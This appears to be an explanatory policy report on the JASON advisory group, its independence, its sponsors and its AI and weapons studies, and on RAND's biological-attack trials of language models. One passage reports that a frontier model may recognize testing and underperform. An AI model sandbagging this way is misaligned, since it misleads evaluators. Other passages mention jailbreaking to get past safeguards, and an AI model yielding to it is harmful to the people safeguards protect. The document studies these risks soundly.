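Being outside the act has drawbacks and benefits. JASON holds closed meetings and does not publicize its membership. In 2019 only the chair and vice chair acknowledged belonging, so a company whose technology JASON rejected might never learn who had rejected it or whom they consulted for. But JASON picks its own members, which makes it harder to pack. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) contrasts it with the Defense Business Board, to which the Trump administration had recently appointed political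 allies.

Financial rules would also not cover an interest that nearly all the members share. The professors who advised the National Science Foundation against broad controls on research belonged to the profession that the controls would have burdened. They may still have been right, and they knew better than most officials how controls would affect a university laboratory. Academics reviewing AI could be similarly biased, for instance toward rules that give them more access to models.

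### Two studies of the Vietnam War

In 1966 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, asked a group of scientists whether technology could stop North Vietnam from moving soldiers and supplies into the South. He suggested that they consider a fence across the trails. Forty-seven scientists worked on the problem that summer under JASON's auspices, although Freeman Dyson, a JASON member, later said that a separate group called JASON East had done the work. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), an antiwar booklet, quotes long passages of the scientists' report from the Pentagon Papers.

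The scientists first examined the American bombing of North Vietnam. They concluded that, as of July 1966, it had had "no measurable direct effect" on the country's ability to support the war at its current level. North Vietnam was mostly agricultural, its transport system was simple and easy to adapt, and most of its weapons came from abroad. They also saw no firm basis for deciding whether any feasible amount of bombing would succeed. These findings contradicted what the military was telling McNamara. According to the Pentagon Papers, the report had a powerful and perhaps decisive influence on him, but the bombing continued until late 1968.

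The scientists proposed a barrier of mines and sensors in place of more bombing of the North. Aircraft would scatter small mines over a strip about 100 kilometers long. Microphones would pick up the explosions when people walked into the minefield, and patrol planes would relay the signals. Other aircraft would then attack the spot with cluster bombs and afterward drop more mines. A second zone would use microphones along the roads to detect trucks. The system would need 20 million mines and 1,600 sensors a month and would cost about $800 million a year.

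The scientists thought the military could install a first version of the barrier in about a year, but expected North Vietnam to learn to cope with it, perhaps quickly. Its forces could clear the mines, trick the sensors, or go around the barrier by sea or through Cambodia. Better equipment would take 18 months to two years.

McNamara approved the barrier sooner than the scientists wanted, according to Palladium. Many of the sensors were unreliable, and the Air Force did not like a computer operator telling it what to bomb. Men and supplies kept moving south. The sensors were more useful in early 1968 at the besieged Marine base of Khe Sanh, where they helped the defenders locate attackers who were gathering. One Marine officer told Congress that American casualties would have been twice as high without the sensors.

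The scientists' analysis of the bombing has held up much better than their proposal for the barrier. They had more than a year of bombing results to examine, but they had to guess how an enemy would adapt to the barrier and whether a reluctant Air Force would cooperate. They had also built the proposal around an idea from McNamara, their sponsor. They were independent enough to reject the military's bombing campaign, but they did not hold his alternative to the same standard.

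A few months later, four members began a study that no agency had requested. A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had remarked to Dyson at a party that it might be good to use a nuclear weapon now and then, to keep the other side guessing. Dyson, Steven Weinberg, Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright asked whether small nuclear weapons would help the United States in Vietnam. They deliberately left out ethics and considered only the military effects.

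They concluded in March 1967 that nuclear weapons would do little against forces spread over a large area. Keeping a strip of land radioactive enough to stop people from crossing it would take thousands of bombs a year. American troops, by contrast, were concentrated in large bases. If the other side got nuclear weapons, perhaps hidden in trucks, it could in the worst case destroy most of the American fighting force in Vietnam.

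The United States did not use nuclear weapons, but the study's part in that is uncertain. Seymour Deitchman, who spent 28 years at the Institute for Defense Analyses, said that as far as he knew, talk of using them stopped after the report. Gordon MacDonald, the institute's executive vice president at the time, believed the report had strongly affected McNamara and President Johnson. Both men worked for the institute, which administered JASON, and the president had many other reasons to avoid a nuclear war.

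Weinberg later admitted that he and his three coauthors had expected their conclusions from the start. He said he would not have helped write the report if he had expected it to favor nuclear weapons. The four men wanted a particular answer even though no sponsor or company had influenced them. Their argument rested on calculations and stated assumptions that other experts could have tested, but few had the chance because the report stayed secret until 2002.

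After the Pentagon Papers revealed the barrier study in 1971, JASON's members came under attack from other academics. At Columbia University, 49 faculty members signed a petition demanding that colleagues leave either JASON or the university. Protesters shouted down members at conferences, and someone set fire to MacDonald's garage. Palladium writes that many members quietly quit. Their careers depended on their universities rather than the Pentagon. A computer scientist today could face a different kind of pressure if their university gets money or computing time from an AI developer.

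### Lasers, interceptors and small nuclear tests

JASON's clearest success began with a problem in optics. Air turbulence blurs telescope images, and in the early 1980s the Pentagon wanted sharper pictures of satellites and a way to send laser beams up through the atmosphere. Engineers could already correct some of the blur by measuring how the air distorted the light from a bright star, then bending a flexible mirror many times a second to cancel the distortion. But most of the sky has no star bright enough for this method.

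In 1982 William Happer, a physicist and JASON member, suggested using a laser to make an artificial star. A layer of sodium atoms surrounds the Earth about 90 kilometers up, and a laser tuned to the right shade of yellow makes the sodium glow wherever the telescope is pointing. The JASON team calculated how bright the spot would be and how well it could be used to correct the telescope's image. Lincoln Laboratory successfully tested the method in the mid-1980s, and large observatories now use these "laser guide stars" routinely.

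The Pentagon kept the research secret until 1991, so JASON could not share its idea with the scientists who had the most peaceful use for it. Two French astronomers thought of the same method and published it in 1985.

In 1989 JASON reviewed Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to defend the United States with thousands of small interceptors in orbit. Each would carry its own sensors and computer and would ram an enemy missile soon after the missile's launch. JASON reportedly found no basic technical flaw that ruled the plan out, but had doubts about how well the interceptors would work against countermeasures. Physicists could work out part of the answer. Because the interceptors would circle the Earth, only a small share would be near the launch sites at any moment, and even fewer would be within reach of a missile whose engines burned out faster. But physicists could not calculate whether the Soviet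 Union would build such missiles or what thousands of interceptors would cost. The government made Brilliant Pebbles part of its missile defense plans in 1990 and canceled it in 1993 without deploying it, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

The 1995 study of nuclear testing had more influence on policy. The United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and some officials wanted an exception for explosions with yields of up to 500 tons of TNT, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The Energy Department asked JASON how much such tests would add to confidence in American weapons. The physicist Sidney Drell led a team that included several experienced weapons designers from the national laboratories.

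The team found that the United States could already have high confidence in its weapons from its long record of tests and analysis. A few 500-ton tests before the ban would add little to that confidence, and small tests would have substantial value only if they continued for years. The team recommended careful inspection of aging weapons and more research into how they work. In August 1995 President Clinton endorsed a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, and in 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

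Finkbeiner writes that the study allowed Clinton to sign. That gives JASON a little too much credit, because Clinton also relied on assurances from the laboratories' directors and insisted on a large research program to replace testing. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Even so, the United States went on to maintain its weapons for decades without an explosive test, as JASON had judged it could. (JASON later studied the aging of the plutonium inside them.)

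This study is a useful precedent for AI because JASON put some weapons designers on the team. Professors could not have learned in one summer what the designers had learned over their careers. Working with the designers, they could question the designers' assumptions and have their own mistakes corrected. But the Energy Department paid for the designers' laboratories and owned the test data, and no agency has that kind of control over an AI developer.

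### How far to trust the record

JASON has also helped end weapons programs. It advised the Pentagon that a tank could not carry a practical rail gun, which fires projectiles with electric current, and the Pentagon ended the Army's program. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department official, spent $20,000 on a JASON review of the "hafnium bomb", which supporters said would fit the power of a small atomic bomb into a hand grenade. According to POGO, Zimmerman wrote that JASON found fatal flaws and Congress soon canceled the program, saving at least tens of millions of dollars.

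In such cases a few good physicists can find the answer quickly, and they have no reason to soften it. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that handing JASON an unworkable technology was "like throwing raw meat to a lion". The sponsor suggested that an agency's own advisory board might politely recommend more research.

However, these examples are a poor sample of JASON's work, because between half and three quarters of its studies are classified and JASON does not formally track what happens to any of them. Agencies have also withheld unclassified reports. The Federation of American Scientists reported that DARPA refused to release a 2016 report on "counterspace", partly because it contained information subject to arms export controls. It also reported (2019) that the Agriculture Department refused that year to release a report on new ways to evaluate crop production.

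Most of JASON's known successes were reported by sponsors, members and admirers, who have little reason to mention studies that were wrong. Some of its best work may also be secret. Members believe they have saved the government billions of dollars by exposing technologies that could not work, but outsiders cannot check the figure.

In the public cases, JASON did best when an experiment or a calculation could settle the question, as with the laser guide star, and was less reliable when the answer depended on how people would use a system or respond to it. Many questions about frontier AI involve both. Scientists in a summer study could probably find a statistical error in a developer's safety tests, but they would have much more trouble predicting what millions of users would do with the model.

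### What part-time members can offer

Part-time work makes candor easier because a professor whom the Pentagon drops still has a university job. This helps explain how JASON's members could refuse DARPA's three candidates in 2002. Several agencies also share the cost. That year JASON received about $1.5 million from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies, according to the Nautilus Institute. Still, one canceled contract can stop all the work at once, as nearly happened in 2019.

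The arrangement is also cheap. JASON's $7 million a year was about an eighth of what RAND's Project Air Force spent in fiscal 2025. Through JASON, biologists, mathematicians and physicists whom no agency could hire full time can work together without giving up their university careers.

JASON cannot test anything continuously. The Pentagon's 2021 requirements for its building include secure briefing rooms, filing cabinets for secret papers, and ten computers for writing the most sensitive reports, but no laboratory or large computing cluster. JASON works intensively from May through August, and the building is on standby for the rest of the year. If an AI developer released a new model between the spring briefing and the October report, JASON would have no staff on hand to repeat the tests.

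Members find it hard to spare even six weeks. Finkbeiner reports that some come for only four days a week, skip summers or attend only certain studies. Others dislike this, because the quality of the work depends on long arguments among people who are all there.

Part-time advisers would find it even harder to keep up with frontier AI. A physicist can judge a rail gun from principles that have not changed in a century, but researchers learn much of what matters about a new AI model by training it, running it and watching it fail. Few professors have the computing power to do that with the largest models. JASON could recruit people from AI developers, but they would bring conflicts of interest that its public rules do not clearly address.

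JASON may also be difficult to copy. Britain tried for years to set up its own version, with help from JASON's leaders, and failed because British physicists did not want to take part. Palladium attributes this to their disdain for applied science, though it may also have mattered that American physicists were used to military funding. A similar group for AI would have to persuade researchers to give up weeks of well-paid work every summer. It would also need a permanent laboratory to run tests between summers, and members who knew enough to tell when the laboratory's results were wrong.

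## What sponsors did with unwelcome advice

JASON lost the support of its main Pentagon sponsor in 2002 and again in 2019, and survived both times. Nobody has shown that a particular finding caused either break. In 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's warheads, withheld JASON findings that were awkward for one of its most expensive programs.

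### The break with DARPA in 2002

Late in 2001, DARPA told JASON to admit two executives, one from an internet company and one from a computer firm, and an engineer from the Washington area. Puzzanghera (2002) reported in *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* that JASON expected new members to have tenure at a research university, a strong research record and time for the long summer session. The members decided that none of the three qualified. DARPA then withdrew its funding of $1.5 million a year, nearly half of JASON's budget.

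DARPA gave a different reason. A spokesperson told Puzzanghera that JASON had been valuable during the Cold War, when the Pentagon needed physicists to work on problems such as detecting submarines, but that it had chosen not to follow DARPA into information technology. JASON's members replied that nearly 40 percent of them had doctorates outside physics and that they had written ten reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. This was a good answer to the charge that they were all physicists, but it did less to show that they hadn't neglected computing.

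Several members thought DARPA wanted control over what they studied. *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (Physics Today, 2002) reports that congressional staff widely saw the demand as political. Some of JASON's findings conflicted with the Bush administration's views on missile defense and on whether the country might need to test nuclear weapons again. But DARPA's director, Tony Tether, declined to comment, and neither article offers evidence that a particular finding provoked him.

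DARPA had a point about computing, because companies were already doing much of the best work in the field and JASON's rule that members must be tenured professors excluded the people doing it. Applied strictly today, the rule would exclude most of the people who train frontier models. Some members worked in industry by 2019, so JASON seems to have relaxed the rule, but it still chooses its own members.

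Other agencies' money reached JASON through DARPA, so the break threatened that funding as well as DARPA's own. On March 26, 2002, Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to the leaders of two House panels that oversee defense. In the letter, which appears in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), he argued that advisers picked by the Pentagon would be less objective. He also warned that JASON needed a decision by April 1 to hold its spring meeting as planned. President Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, publicly praised JASON.

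Finkbeiner writes that the defense secretary's office sent a polite note to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees DARPA, asking whether JASON was worth keeping. The research office decided it was and signed a $3.3 million contract on May 10, about five weeks before the summer study, Physics Today reported. JASON's chair, Steven Koonin, said the gap had delayed some counterterrorism work, less than a year after the September 11 attacks.

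Finkbeiner concluded in 2011 that a government that wants disinterested advice needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you". She also thought JASON's position seemed secure by then, but in 2019 the research office that had rescued JASON dropped it.

### The canceled contract of 2019

By 2019 every agency ordered its JASON studies through one Pentagon contract with MITRE, an official told Aftergood (2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). The five-year contract paid for no work by itself, but any agency could add an order for a study to it. It was due to expire on March 31. The Pentagon had been preparing a replacement since November and had expected to announce the winning bidder in mid-March.

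On March 28 the Pentagon wrote to MITRE that it was canceling the replacement contract. Its research and engineering office explained that it now needed only one study, so a contract for many did not "make economic sense at this time". Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) quotes the letter. A spokesperson told Defense News that the department might still hire JASON for single studies, perhaps on electronic warfare, though other contractors could bid for the same work.

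The decision would also have stopped studies for other agencies, which could order about 15 a year through the contract. A person who knew the program told Defense One that JASON could not run on just one study. MITRE stopped supporting the group, as the letter instructed. *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?* (Mecklin, 2019) cited a report that MITRE had until April 30 to close the program.

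At least one major customer, the NNSA, had little warning of the termination. At a House hearing on April 9, Jim Cooper, the Tennessee Democrat who chaired the strategic forces subcommittee, asked NNSA head Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew about it. She knew that "something was going on", but had to ask her staff to find out more. Her agency was trying to commission two JASON studies at the time.

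By April 25 the NNSA had invited bids to take over the contract, and it kept JASON going for the coming year. On May 3 senators and representatives from both parties wrote to the acting defense secretary that the cancellation could damage national security. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they asked him to find JASON a permanent home in the Pentagon's research office, its acquisition office or the NNSA.

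In December Congress directed the Pentagon to seek a new arrangement with JASON through the acquisition office. The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON for fiscal 2021. The House added $3 million to cover the group's overhead, FAS reported, and the final defense bill authorized it.

The Pentagon's motive was never established. The official who explained the contract to Aftergood did not know why it was cancelled, and the research office refused to discuss the decision. Aftergood thought it was part of a wider effort by agencies to limit outside scientific advice, and pointed out that the Navy had recently closed its research advisory committee.

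The stated reason makes some sense, since an office that wanted one study had little reason to pay the overhead of a program that mostly served others, and $3 million is a large part of what JASON costs in a year. But the Pentagon could have asked the other agencies to share the overhead, as Congress later required, instead of canceling the replacement three days before the old contract expired. It could also have afforded to wait, since it was asking for $9 billion more for research and engineering than the year before.

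Some former officials doubted that the government had much to lose from the cancellation. Loren DeJonge Schulman, who had worked at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, told Defense News that someone should find out who had used JASON's studies and whether the studies had helped. A former intelligence official had come across only one JASON study in more than ten years, and said its findings "didn't really represent reality". The official also thought people were too quick to see a sinister motive behind the cancellation. One study is weak evidence against a group that has written hundreds, but JASON does not track what happens to its reports, so its defenders also had mostly anecdotes.

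### How fast warhead cores age

JASON kept working, and in 2020 it advised the Census Bureau on analyzing business data securely and the National Science Foundation on how large fleets of satellites affect telescopes. The foundation also commissioned and published the 2024 study of research security, which it needed to meet requirements in two laws, including the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

The NNSA has been less willing to publish JASON's work. Since 2006 it has repeatedly paid JASON to study plutonium pits, the cores of a nuclear weapon's first stage. Ordinary explosives compress the pit until a chain reaction begins. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, so an old pit might eventually fail to work as designed.

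The United States made plutonium pits in large numbers at Rocky Flats in Colorado until 1989 and has made few since. Under a plan adopted in 2018, the NNSA intends to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 a year at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026). In 2019 Congress required the agency to be able to make 80 a year. *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) puts the expected cost of the plants at more than $30 billion. That spending is urgent if pits age quickly.

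In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of warhead first stage had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". The pits, the plutonium cores of these stages, are roughly 37 to 48 years old in today's stockpile. In 2009 JASON studied the programs that refurbish old warheads and found no evidence that aging or refurbishment had made it riskier to certify deployed warheads as reliable. This weakened the case for replacing them with new designs, and the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis wrote that it should end the idea of replacement altogether (Lewis 2009, in *JASON LEP Study*). Finkbeiner credits a JASON study with helping to stop a new warhead that the Bush administration had wanted.

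In 2018 Senate appropriators told the NNSA to have JASON look at aging again. The request was too broad for one summer, so JASON wrote a short letter in November 2019. It found no "impending issues for the stockpile" but complained that the weapons laboratories had not given research on aging enough priority. It also urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible". JASON argued that new factories would take so long to build that, even if everything went well, some pits would be 80 years old by the time production restarted. In its cover letter to the Senate, NNSA (2020) agreed with all of JASON's findings and recommendations and restated its goal of at least 80 pits a year.

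When JASON wrote that letter, it had recently depended on the NNSA for its survival, and the NNSA wanted new pits. This does not show that JASON adjusted its advice, which gave a technical reason for haste and criticized the NNSA's own laboratories. The NNSA had also settled on its production plan before the study began. But because the NNSA was its only rescuer, JASON would have difficulty proving that gratitude played no part.

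Congress ordered a full JASON study of plutonium aging in the energy and water appropriations act for fiscal 2024. The two-page unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is dated March 25, 2026, and its cover restricts distribution to the NNSA and its contractors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the production program, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. In July the NNSA provided one with the title and date visible but every finding blanked out, citing an exemption that mostly covers the government's internal deliberations.

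JASON's earlier assessments of plutonium aging had come with public summaries. In *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked whether the NNSA was suppressing results that ran counter to its program. The agency released the whole summary on August 7, more than four months after JASON finished it, but was still withholding the full report as of September.

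JASON found that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the degradation seen so far did not cast doubt on how well the weapons would work today. Before 2010, tests had found no harmful changes in plutonium as old as the stockpile's, partly because the metal repairs some of its own radiation damage. After 2010, researchers began to see some effects in both old plutonium and artificially aged samples. The NNSA started a ten-year research plan in 2021, and in the first five years researchers found gradual changes in the metal's properties.

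JASON was more cautious about the future. It expected the laboratories to have updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal 2030 if the research got enough money and priority. It wanted them to use a delayed facility for experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, before fiscal 2030 if possible and by fiscal 2035 at the latest. It warned that some statistical analyses, especially of old data collected for other purposes, were difficult and risky, and said outside experts should review them rigorously. The public summary contains no new estimate of how long pits will last, so it doesn't confirm or withdraw the 100-year figure from 2006.

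JASON's recommendation on pit production is easy to quote selectively. JASON told the NNSA to prioritize the experiments "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" to deal with future aging problems, but it did not specify how many pits the country should be able to make, or by when.

Jay Coghlan, head of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, said in a news release that Fretwell quotes that the aging argument for new factories "doesn't really hold water". Fretwell noted that JASON had nevertheless recommended continuing with production plans, and that the NNSA interpreted the study differently from its critics. In *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) acknowledge the recommendation but stress that JASON no longer expressed the urgency it had in 2019. They argue that the study does not support a requirement for 80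 pits a year, let alone 205.

JASON found no urgent aging problem, as the critics say, but it hadn't found one in 2019 either, when it called for haste. Its view of the existing pits barely changed between the two studies, while its language about production became much milder. The public summary supports neither making 80 pits a year nor stopping. Slow aging is compatible with building a factory as insurance, particularly since the NNSA expects to finish the Savannah River plant between late 2031 and mid-2035. How much capacity to build as insurance, and whether to make pits for new warheads, are policy questions that JASON normally avoids.

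JASON gave its sponsor, the NNSA, a finding that weakened the case for a favored program. The NNSA kept the finding from the public for a time, while Congress was considering funding for the program. Such a finding can reflect well on the adviser and still come out too late to influence a decision.

### Advisory boards since 2025

Most federal science advisory committees do not choose their own members. Agencies created many of them and often pick the members, so an official who dislikes a committee can replace its members or let their terms run out. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle 2026), published by NPR in August 2026, reported that the government had dismissed hundreds of outside experts since President Trump took office. An official who dislikes JASON can only stop buying its studies.

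In early 2026 the Pentagon merged the Defense Science Board, which had advised it since 1956, with the newer Defense Innovation Board to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The defense secretary had appointed the old board's members and could decide each year whether to renew them. A merger can save money and end duplication, so it is weak evidence that the Pentagon wanted to silence anyone. Senior Pentagon users had also strongly disliked the old board's 1997 report on federally funded research centers, yet the board lasted almost another thirty years. Still, a merger lets a secretary choose new members without explaining why the old ones left.

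Congress may give the new board more security by writing it into permanent law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a section that would do this and another that would modify JASON's advisory role.

### What protected the advisers

Other agencies wanted JASON's work in both 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 one of them stepped in within weeks. But all their orders depended on a contract that one Pentagon office could end, so having many customers did not prevent the emergency. An AI center with several sponsors would be safer if each could keep paying after another left. The rule that a departing sponsor must offer the others a chance to take over would help, but it covers only federally funded research centers.

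Members of Congress defended JASON partly because they used it. Finkbeiner writes that Congress has occasionally refused to renew money for a weapons program until JASON had reviewed it. A body that reports only to its sponsor has fewer chances to win allies there. JASON also loses allies when they leave Congress, as Holt and Cooper both have.

The directive that the U.S. Congress passed in 2019 makes it much harder to cancel JASON suddenly. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees and then wait 180 days before ending its arrangement with JASON, whereas in 2019 it gave MITRE three days. It must also send the committees a report on JASON's studies from the past four years, what they cost, and where the government could get comparable advice. However, the law only tells the Pentagon to "seek" an arrangement and provides no money, so the department was able to request none the following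 year.

By contrast, a law that orders a particular study can make an agency ask a question it might otherwise avoid. Congress required the NNSA to find out how fast its plutonium pits were aging, which an agency might never have asked if it suspected that the answer would be inconvenient. The requirement also gave JASON work. A similar law could make an agency commission an outside assessment of an AI model it had already decided to buy.

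JASON is not protected by a right to publish, because the sponsor owns each report. In the plutonium case, outsiders had to use the public records law to get even an unclassified summary. When people asked for JASON's reports on crop production and counterspace, the Agriculture Department and DARPA withheld them on similar grounds.

A contract could instead require the sponsor to release an unclassified summary within, say, 60 days and to explain in writing anything it removed. This would be harder to arrange for frontier models, because a developer that voluntarily shares its weights and test results might share less if the center could publish a critical summary. The developer might also insist on reviewing the text first, and the government would then have to prevent that review from becoming another way to suppress findings.

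## What these institutions have said and done about AI

### JASON on artificial general intelligence

Three years before it canceled JASON's contract, the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked the group to explain the recent advances in AI and assess whether they were leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do any intellectual task a person can. The office wrote in its instructions that the Pentagon "must develop the science base" for such machines. But in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON advised the office to spend modestly on AGI and saw more promise in AI that helps people do their jobs.

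Much of the report explains deep learning, which trains a layered network of simple calculating units by showing it many examples and adjusting the connections between units to reduce its mistakes. JASON admired the results. The error rate for labeling images fell from 25 percent in 2011 to about 3 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

But JASON considered deep learning weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so a network that labels images has to divide up a space with three million dimensions. Pictures of animals fill only tiny, tangled parts of that space, and nobody can check what the network does in the rest of the space. JASON's example was a photograph that a network had correctly labeled a panda, with 57.7 percent confidence. Researchers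 calculated which changes to the pixels would push the network's answer most directly toward "gibbon", scaled them down to 0.007 of their size, and added them to the photograph. A person would still see a panda, but the network now labeled it a gibbon, with 99.3 percent confidence.

This warning has held up. People still get language models to ignore their safeguards by wording prompts carefully, a practice called jailbreaking. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* treats such unpredictable behavior as an extremely hard technical problem. Testing has also become harder for a reason JASON did not discuss. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a frontier model may recognize that it is being tested and perform below its real ability.

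JASON was also right that leading research was increasingly limited to large organizations with plenty of data and chips. If a network and its training data both double in size, training takes about four times as much computation. In 2016 researchers generally chose networks that 8 to 16 graphics chips could train within two weeks. Developers now train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips for months. JASON recommended that the Pentagon give its researchers shared data sets and access to large groups of chips.

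JASON was much less successful at judging where the technology would lead. It wrote that most computer scientists considered the claimed existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". It attributed these fears to predictions about AGI, which it described as a small field that showed no sign of the rapid progress in the rest of AI. JASON quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who saw no imminent threat to humankind and thought that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. The Federation of American Scientists went further in a summary, suggesting that sentient machines might always remain fiction.

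The narrower claim, that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind, was correct in 2017. But the research JASON considered separate from AGI has since produced models that write software, prove theorems and work for hours on their own. Experts still disagree about whether AI could threaten human survival, but ignorance of the field no longer explains the fear. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work JASON drew on to explain deep learning, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

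JASON came close to predicting how language models would develop. Its report included a picture of a street scene with an accordion player, and JASON wrote that no computer could yet discuss whether another person in the picture would put money in the player's tip bag. It added that deep learning might manage this with a large enough record of human activity. JASON also described how a network could learn language by predicting the next word of a sentence, then use what it had learned to translate or answer questions. Yet it called the lack of large, labeled data sets perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning. Predicting the next word needs no labels, because the text already contains the answer. Language models still start their training by predicting the next word, though they use a type of network that Google researchers introduced five months after JASON's report.

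Several of JASON's other claims are also easy to check:

| JASON's claim in January 2017 | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Policy was holding back self-driving cars more than technology was | Wrong. Waymo opened its fully driverless taxi service to the general public only in late 2020. A later chapter of JASON's own report lists unsolved problems, such as snow and missing lane markings. |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying to raise a score, was advancing rapidly | Right. Developers now use it to train language models to reason and to finish long tasks. |
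| Statistical models with built-in assumptions would remain fruitful alongside deep learning | Partly right. They are still useful where data is scarce, but large networks have overtaken them in most general tasks. |
| Deep learning would become one component of hybrid systems | Partly right. Language models now use search engines and other software, but the network does most of the work. |
| AI systems would need regular retraining, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules would have to allow for it | Right. |

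The report does not name its authors, so outsiders cannot tell how many were computer scientists. A shortage of computer scientists was probably not the main problem, because JASON's view of AGI was close to that of many leading AI researchers, and the language models that later changed experts' minds did not exist yet.

Which experts JASON heard from may have mattered more. The sponsor arranged three days of briefings by nine academics, seven government officials and one company employee, Peter Norvig of Google. One of the academics, Stuart Russell, had signed the 2015 open letter on AI that JASON cited, so the members did hear from someone who took the risks seriously. But nobody came from OpenAI or DeepMind, which were openly trying to build AGI. Their researchers could have explained why they expected larger networks to do so much more, though they might have been wrong too, and they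 had an interest in making their goal sound achievable.

JASON showed its independence when it told its sponsor, an office interested in AGI, that the subject deserved little money. The advice was honest but turned out to be poor.

In December 2017 JASON also reported to the health department on AI in medicine. The department's summary, *Hype to Reality*, stresses JASON's conclusion that the advances were real. Aftergood (2018), in *JASON*, notes the group's warnings that progress would depend on access to private health data and that misleading apps and websites had already appeared.

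### RAND's trial on biological attacks

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether language models from the summer of 2023 helped people plan a biological attack better than the internet alone.

Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers. RAND gave each team one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe or a private military company preparing the way for an invasion. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a language model, and a third had the internet and a different model. RAND assigned the teams at random. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan. Teams generally included someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models, but not all members were specialists in bioterrorism.

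Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 to 9. The biologists judged whether the science would work, and the security experts judged whether the attackers could carry out the operation. They discussed their disagreements over two days before giving final scores. RAND combined the results in a "viability" score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

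This formula penalizes a plan that is good in only one respect. One team scored 4.50 for its operation but 1.25 for its biology. The ordinary average of those scores is about 2.9, but the team's viability score was 2.37.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, compared with 3.64 for teams with one of the models and 2.96 for teams with the other. Overall, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than teams without one (p = 0.64), meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough to use.

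Twelve teams are too few to rule out a meaningful effect. RAND's figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the results are compatible with anything from the models lowering scores by about 1.2 points to raising them by about 0.8.

The people on a team seemed to matter more than the model. RAND added two teams with little experience of either biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. A third added team, skilled at jailbreaking, scored highest, at 5.24. But only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND also found that this team owed its good biology score to reading published papers carefully, not to the model.

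One model refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. The trial therefore measured the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. A model with the same knowledge and weaker safeguards might have helped more, although the other model answered more freely and the teams using it did worse.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that existing language models could not help plan a biological attack, and recommended watching future ones. RAND announced that language models did not increase the risk of such an attack. Walsh (2024) argued that this overstated the result, because the trial covered only planning. It did not include laboratory work, where an attacker might need help most. RAND acknowledged this limit in the report.

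The result counts in favor of RAND's independence. Open Philanthropy, a major donor to RAND's AI work, worried about AI catastrophes, but RAND still published a finding that made one of them look less likely.

### What RAND found in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025 RAND had published the opposite conclusion. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* examined conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and found that they gave accurate technical instructions. It also disputed the common reassurance that making a biological weapon takes skills that people learn only by practice and cannot write down. Its examples included a Norwegian extremist who managed to make complex chemicals for a bomb.

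The models had improved, but RAND had also asked a different question. The 2024 trial compared people who had a model with people who did not. The later paper showed that models could put useful knowledge into words, but it had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much they added to what a determined person could find elsewhere. The bomb maker is also an imperfect comparison, because making a bomb does not require keeping organisms alive.

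Other RAND researchers looked for quicker ways to test models. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used software to grade the instructions that language models wrote for common laboratory procedures. The instructions were relevant, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous check of the grading software before relying on it. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how often models refuse dangerous biology questions, notes that trials with people are slow, expensive and ethically difficult. It also describes a risk index for biological AI tools that RAND developed with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

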